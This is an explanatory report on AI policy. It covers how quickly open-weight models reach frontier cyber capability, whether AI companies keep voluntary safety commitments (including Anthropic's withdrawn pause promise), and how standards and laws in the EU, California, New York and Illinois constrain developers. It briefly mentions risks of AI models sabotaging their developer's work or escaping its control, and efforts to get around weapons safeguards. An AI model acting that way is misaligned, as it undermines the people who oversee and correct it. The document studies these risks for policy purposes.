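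Some defences can't be finished in that time. If hospitals need nine months to replace vulnerable software, they will be exposed for six months before they finish on 1 January of the following year.

This has already happened on roughly this timescale. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would bring open models to that level between August and November, although AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat such large jumps. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

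Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. People often don't know they have been attacked, and the polls don't cover hospitals or companies. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that misuse rises as soon as a capability becomes available.

### The decision to publish

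A few tools still affect small actors, mostly by acting on others they depend on. The most powerful is the developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights.

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix a weak safeguard the same day or withdraw the model entirely. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. But once people have copied a published model's parameters to their own machines, the developer cannot find, update or switch off the copies. Deleting the original would only stop new downloads from that one site.

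A developer can hold back a model for more testing and still publish it next year, but cannot undo publishing it too early.

Withholding model weights also has drawbacks. AISI, which takes misuse seriously, says that open models let people keep their data private, avoid depending on a provider that might change or withdraw the model, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers compromise by giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, but this would not help the small businesses that rely on open models.

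It is also unclear who could make developers hold back. The open models that lead most of these comparisons come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so an American standard or a promise among American companies would not apply to them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

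### Checks on users and on physical supplies

Many small users rely on hosted models, so the safeguards on those models matter even though open models exist. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anyone those safeguards turn away has to use an open model that is some months behind. Monitoring how hosted models are used can also slow distillation, since a rival has to send a closed model a very large number of questions to copy it.

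Cloud companies could check who is renting their chips and why. Ansari rates such identity checks as feasible in the near term, but notes that a customer can spread work over several providers so that no provider sees all of it. One proposal would have each provider count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. Researchers have trained software to distinguish AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

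These checks are better suited to catching a large training run than a small actor using a finished model, because someone who rents enough chips to run Kimi K3 looks like thousands of other business customers. Identity checks might still deter a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, at least until a similarly capable model can run on a single graphics card at home.

Biological weapons offer a later point at which to intervene, because a person with a model's instructions still has to obtain materials and equipment. Pilz and colleagues propose controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make to a customer's specification. A screener does not need to know which model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. But a single supplier that doesn't screen could give anyone a way around the screening, and a cyberattack involves no comparable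 purchase.

### Is it better to limit access or to prepare for the harm?

Many people conclude from this that access limits can only delay the spread of these tools. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance this way. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, that they are right, and that organisations therefore have to prepare.

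Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences. Making models behave well is only one part of it, and resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central. Resilience means society's ability to withstand harm, limit it and recover, for instance through faster software updates, reliable backups and hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail. Narayanan and Kapoor set out much of this thinking in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The new essay also announces a research organisation that will work on resilience, so its founders have some stake in the conclusion.

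Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how institutions would coordinate if prevention failed. Better preparation is neglected, as care is in a race, because one party pays for it while everyone shares the benefits. Mengesha recommends borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, with responses agreed in advance, shared protocols and standing bodies where the parties already know each other.

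The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. But the 50 or more experts ITPro consulted could not agree on what "resilience" covers, and some meant little more than restoring a company's files after an AI agent deletes them. Meanwhile, some important systems may be getting more fragile. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

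Defenders have one large advantage in being able to use better models. If the strongest closed models are half a year ahead, the companies that own them can find and fix software flaws before weaker models find the same flaws. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes a similar case for open models. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, and he says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

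Both are probably right about different victims. A browser maker with automatic updates can protect most of its users within days of finding a flaw, so it gains a great deal from a strong model. A hospital with old equipment and no spare staff gains much less, because it already knows about many of its flaws and lacks the money and time to fix them. Access limits can provide some of that time, so they are less opposed to resilience than the argument suggests. Few defences can be ready without a longer lag, but the lag is valuable mainly if somebody uses it to build them.

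The case against relying on resilience is strongest for harms that favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a weak protein model, for which even a very good model cannot quickly find a cure. Even a fast vaccine programme would start after people had begun to die. A model that nobody can control is a harder case, since defenders could not safely use a better one against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, rejects the essay's premise, arguing that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. If so, experience of recovering from ordinary accidents and attacks may be a poor guide.

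Kapoor and colleagues can answer that wanting more resilience doesn't mean abandoning every other defence, and the evidence favours them on most harms. Open models are already good enough for much fraud and hacking, and access rules can't recall models that have been released. For the few capabilities that could kill very large numbers of people, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development and spread in advance, perhaps with moratoria on particular areas of research. Such a restriction would have to take effect before the first capable model was published, and it would have to cover every country with a developer able to publish one.

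## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they make?

The companies that train the strongest AI models decide how thoroughly to test them, how well to guard them and whether to publish them. Since 2023 they have made many public promises about those decisions, most of which carry no penalty if broken. They have generally kept the promises that demand little of them and that outsiders can check. The best-known promise that could have put a company behind its competitors was Anthropic's commitment to pause, which Anthropic withdrew after 29 months without ever having had to act on it.

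### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find weaknesses), share information about risks, report what their models can and cannot do, and protect model weights from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

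Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and answered each for all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had kept that part of the promise.

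OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 52%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, scored at least two-thirds, and no other company scored above 53%.

The 16 companies averaged only 17% on the three questions about securing model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. This gap is worrying because a thief could publish a stolen model and eliminate its lead over open models.

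But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Some of the 11 companies may guard their models well, while others have little to guard because they largely do not develop models.

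The method can also be too generous. Companies earned points based on their own accounts of what they do, and did not lose them for contradictory behaviour. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. The 52% is therefore the share of promises with public evidence behind them, and the share that companies kept could be higher or lower.

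Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, before the team settled them. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the wording of the commitments, one of which is to "advance privacy". If researchers who have studied a promise can't agree on how to score it, a company accused of breaking it will usually have a defence.

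A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. Sharing non-public information with the government doesn't attract customers, and Wang and colleagues found evidence of it at only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

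Companies should be easier to hold to the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, because each company is supposed to set out in its framework, in advance, what tests it will run and how it will respond.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, assessed the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had promised to publish one but had not. A third of the 18 companies, some of which joined after the original 16 signatories, had therefore not kept a promise that was about as easy to keep and to check as a promise can be.

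The study has 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The table shows the results for each of the study's four areas.

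| Area | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis (how much risk is too much) | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy much from each other and from older industries. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Even the combined score is low in analysis, because nobody has a good method yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

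These scores rate only companies' written frameworks, so a company with careful staff and a thin framework would score badly, and one that set its danger thresholds far too high could score well as long as it wrote them down. SaferAI also chose the benchmark itself and made it deliberately demanding. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, an assessment that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking therefore deserves less weight than the finding that all 12 documents contain little that outsiders could hold a company to.

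Discretionary wording is a large part of the reason. If a company promises to stop training when a model passes a named test, and not to resume until a named safeguard is in place, an outsider with access to the test results could tell whether it kept its word. But a company that promises only to "consider" a pause "as appropriate" can keep training without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like these in most of the frameworks, applied to decisions as important as whether to pause.

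Several companies also measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. This is partly reasonable, since a model that gives criminals nothing new does little extra harm. But each release moves the baseline. If every company promised never to release a model more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, eight successive releases at that limit would more than double the risk (1.1^8 = 2.14) without any company breaking its promise.

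Companies can also fail to keep precise promises. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack skills. The final version, which xAI published in August, did not include the thresholds.

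### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

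The commitment to pause followed from this structure. If its models' capabilities grew faster than Anthropic could build the safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would also have to press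 the US government to act. An ordinary competitor could therefore set off the exception. Both versions put the clause where few readers would notice it, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

Anthropic had also loosened some smaller promises. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed all this itself, and outsiders probably would not have discovered the late tests otherwise. It judged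 that the 2024 lapses posed minimal risk.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no commitment to pause whenever safeguards fall behind. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement.

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

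Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected clear warning signs to lead to joint action, but politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.

The higher safety levels also looked too hard for one company to reach alone. In a report, RAND described its most demanding security standard, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible." Meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

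Competition from rivals was behind all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

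The argument about rivals is the strongest of these. It fits the race described earlier, in which a developer that is careful alone loses a great deal and makes the world only slightly safer. Ambiguity is a weaker reason to give up a pause. Anthropic says it had dealt with unclear results before by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards. It could have kept that rule, though the burden would have grown with each level. Anthropic also conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went ahead.

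The timing of version 3.0 is somewhat suspicious because it removed a requirement just as it was about to apply. The old policy had two thresholds for models that automate AI research. At the lower one, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but added that it was getting hard to be confident of this. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only one roughly as high as the old upper one. Anthropic did not avoid the subject, since it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in the meantime.

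### What replaced it

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic must also now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut important parts from the public version. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

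Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on competitors.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
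| Close competitors with weak or unknown safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is probably the most likely situation and is also the most dangerous, because in the racing models described earlier, a leader cuts the most corners when a rival is close behind. The second row applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

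Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, after readers said the wording could be clearer, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, redefined the research threshold, which now counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

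METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined one part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

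The old policy required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready when it reached the top research threshold, or stop. At that threshold, the new policy calls for working on the Roadmap, publishing more and accepting outside review, with a delay only in the situations in the table. Anthropic delayed training its next model later that month, so a company can slow down without a standing promise that forces it to.

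This sequence lends some support to another argument for the change. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic believed that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Once that risk was gone, the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast. The new policy may not be the only reason, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. But everyone else benefits when a developer is willing to admit crossing a threshold, even if the threshold no longer stops the developer.

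Outsiders still see only part of the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed a lot from METR's published work because the details could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that this made it harder for others to check.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

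Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing one despite an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies the release would attract much less attention. A pause would also have been a convincing warning. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also argued that if the real obstacle was collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

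They became more positive after closer study. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they had never thought a pause likely and wanted Anthropic to be honest about that. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the public cannot use. Their overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors respond.

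The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other in future. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

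Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise required it to hold back a model, so strictly speaking it did not break the promise. But the difference is small for anyone who had relied on the promise, which mattered only because it would require Anthropic to pause later, when stopping would be expensive. A legislator who thought in 2024 that such promises made a law less urgent would have been wrong either way.

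Williams and Freund are probably right that keeping a promise nobody would honour is worse than dropping it. That doesn't excuse letting people believe in it for more than two years. It also means that other companies' frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, deserve the same doubt wherever they mention a pause.

### What the old policy achieved

The commitments changed Anthropic's behaviour while they lasted. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards. To meet that standard, it built better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the commitments led staff to treat such work as a condition of launching a model, and that the cost was reasonable.

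Its competitors may have felt some of the same pressure. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three developers whose test results led them to add safeguards against biological misuse. All three had frameworks, but they also had similar test results, which might have worried them even without a framework.

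Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, which suggests they were imitating Anthropic. Most of the rest came later, and Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, after governments had obtained the Seoul promise. So Anthropic's example and the governments' request probably both contributed. Laws in California, New York and the EU now build on these frameworks, which may prove to be the old policy's most lasting result.

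*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way good practices spread between AI companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing the company he runs, and he gives no figures. Losing recruits could plausibly lead a competitor to adopt a practice that requires little sacrifice, but it would be a much weaker reason to stop training its best model.

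### Which promises last

The table compares several promises by what they cost and how easily an outsider can check them. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House) | Very low | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | Yes | 12 companies had, 6 had not |
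| Publish evaluation results (xAI) | Low | Yes | Not kept for Grok 4 |
| Secure model weights (White House) | Moderate to high | Barely | 17% average for public evidence |
| Activate ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic) | Moderate | In part | Kept, after narrowing the security standard |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Possibly very high | Only with clear thresholds | Withdrawn |

The effect on a company's business seems to matter most. Companies did best at keeping promises that also helped their business or at least did not slow it down. Meeting ASL-3 was a real burden for Anthropic, but the company could do it without giving up a release. It also helps if a promise is easy to check, though xAI and the six companies without frameworks show that this is not enough when nobody imposes a penalty.

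The evidence is thin. Anthropic accounts for two of the six rows, partly because it has published more about its own failures than most of its competitors. The method used for the White House promises counts a company's silence as failure, so a promise that is hard to check would score badly even if every company kept it. Promises that might become expensive also tend to be vaguer, because companies have more reason to word them loosely, which makes it hard to separate the effects of cost and vagueness on whether promises are kept.

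Anthropic's new Roadmap includes a safety goal that is specific and has a deadline. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that would find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards to. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October. This is good work if the claim is right, but Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and the goal never required it to hold back a model.

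Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be precise, fitted to each company's business and open to public verification. That would help with vagueness, but companies would still lose as much by pausing, and a company that expected to be caught breaking a precise promise might withdraw it sooner.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Most of the six will probably hire an auditor and appoint a committee, because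 both cost little compared with a training run and outsiders can see whether a company has done them. A serious fault found by an auditor weeks before a model's launch would be a harder test of the accord, because acting on it would cost far more.

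## Do industry standards bind once the law refers to them?

The White House accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, but some legislators have attached fines to documents that companies or industry committees wrote. How much those documents bind anyone depends first on what they require.

### What a certificate shows

A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations agree to use, such as the one that sets the dimensions of shipping containers. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. Experts from national standards bodies drafted it, and those bodies voted on the text. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its work with AI. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation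 may leave some out if it records its reasons.

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which examines its documents and interviews its staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, and covers only the parts of the business that the company submitted for certification.

The AI Risk Management Framework is looser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in January 2023 after consulting the public. It groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), offers no certificate and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

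Both documents deal with procedures, as does ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality management. A factory could follow the same procedure every time and still make life jackets that sink. A standard for outcomes would test whether the life jackets float. Under the US standard for motorcycle helmets, for example, testers drop a helmet with a dummy head inside, and the helmet fails if the head's acceleration exceeds 400 times that of gravity.

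There is no agreed figure for a model's ability to help make a pathogen or escape its developer's control. Companies barely define tolerable risk in their own safety frameworks, so a standards committee would have little to copy. A certificate still has some value, because a company that must name someone responsible for each risk is less likely to overlook a risk. But the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025 gave customers no way to judge whether the company's promise to pause would last.

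### Why industry has so much influence

Companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Without those people, a standards committee might well write tests that are out of date or impossible to run. Companies can also afford to send staff to years of meetings, which a charity or university department often cannot. The businesses that a standard will constrain therefore tend to have the most people on the committee that writes it.

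The way committees reach decisions adds to this influence. ISO works by consensus, which requires that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, though it doesn't require unanimity. A few determined companies may therefore be able to get a numerical limit replaced by the word "appropriate". Procedures are also easier to agree on than limits, because each company can follow the same procedure and keep its own limit. Large companies may even welcome a demanding standard if it burdens smaller competitors more.

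Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios they used to test whether they could survive a downturn, according to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025). After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to work out the effects. Ayobami wants AI regulators to similarly define each level of risk through examples of what a model can do, then specify how a developer must respond. This would be harder for AI because the Federal Reserve had long records of recessions, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

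### How a voluntary document gains force

A law can give a company credit for following a standard. In the EU, "harmonised" standards are those the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's official journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. It may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some protection from liability to companies that follow NIST's framework and discover their own violations through internal review.

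A code of practice can serve a similar purpose and is quicker to write. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing it does not exempt them from the Act.

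Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to prove compliance by other means.

Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even if no law mentions it, but they don't have to accept that following it was enough. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

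Legislators could also weaken this route. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Courts would then be less able to hold developers liable for harm caused by carelessness.

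Buyers and insurers can also push developers to meet a standard. A government department or a bank can demand a certificate in its contracts, and a developer without one loses the sale. Insurers can charge uncertified developers more or refuse to cover them. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory now called UL, which tested electrical goods for them. But these pressures work best for ordinary losses. Buyers do not usually pay for harm to strangers, and no insurer could pay for a pandemic, so a policy would probably cap or exclude that risk.

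### What four laws require

The EU and three American states now give safety frameworks a place in law.

| | EU AI Act and its code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
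| What they must publish | Summary of training content | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | AI Office and outside evaluators | State emergency office reviews incident reports | New office in the financial regulator | Independent auditor, every year |
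| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The three state laws share most of their wording. According to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include danger thresholds, outside assessments, the theft of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model.

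One of the ten subjects a developer must describe under SB 53 is how it incorporates national and international standards. The law does not name a standard or require the developer to follow one, so a company could satisfy that part of the law by truthfully describing very limited use of standards.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes slightly further by requiring a description "in detail". It also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. Illinois has a similar filing duty. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, was the first of these state laws to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

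Laws in all three states require developers with large training runs to report critical incidents and publish basic information about each frontier model they release, even if they have little revenue. But the fines for failing to do so apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could therefore break these rules without being fined under them.

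### What a fine costs

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. That percentage is lower for larger companies, whereas the EU's maximum fine increases with turnover.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
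| $10 billion | 0.01% | 53 minutes | $300 million |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | 5 minutes | $3 billion |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. Before that, a first violation could have cost a company up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million. Even the original $10 million fine would have been only 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

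Suppose that company could gain $10 million by releasing a model a week before it had finished the assessments in its framework. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the state were certain to win in court. Three further violations at $3 million each would bring the total to $10 million, only enough to cancel the gain. Under the EU's maximum of $300 million, the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of being fined were more than one in 30. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be more than one in three.

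The total American penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53. A careless release might cost the company several million dollars if each missed assessment counts as a separate violation, but at most $1 million if the whole release counts as one.

The EU fines have applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Losing that access could cost a company much more than a fine. A company that earned 20% of its revenue in Europe would lose that 20% if the Commission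 shut it out for a year, which is nearly seven times the maximum fine.

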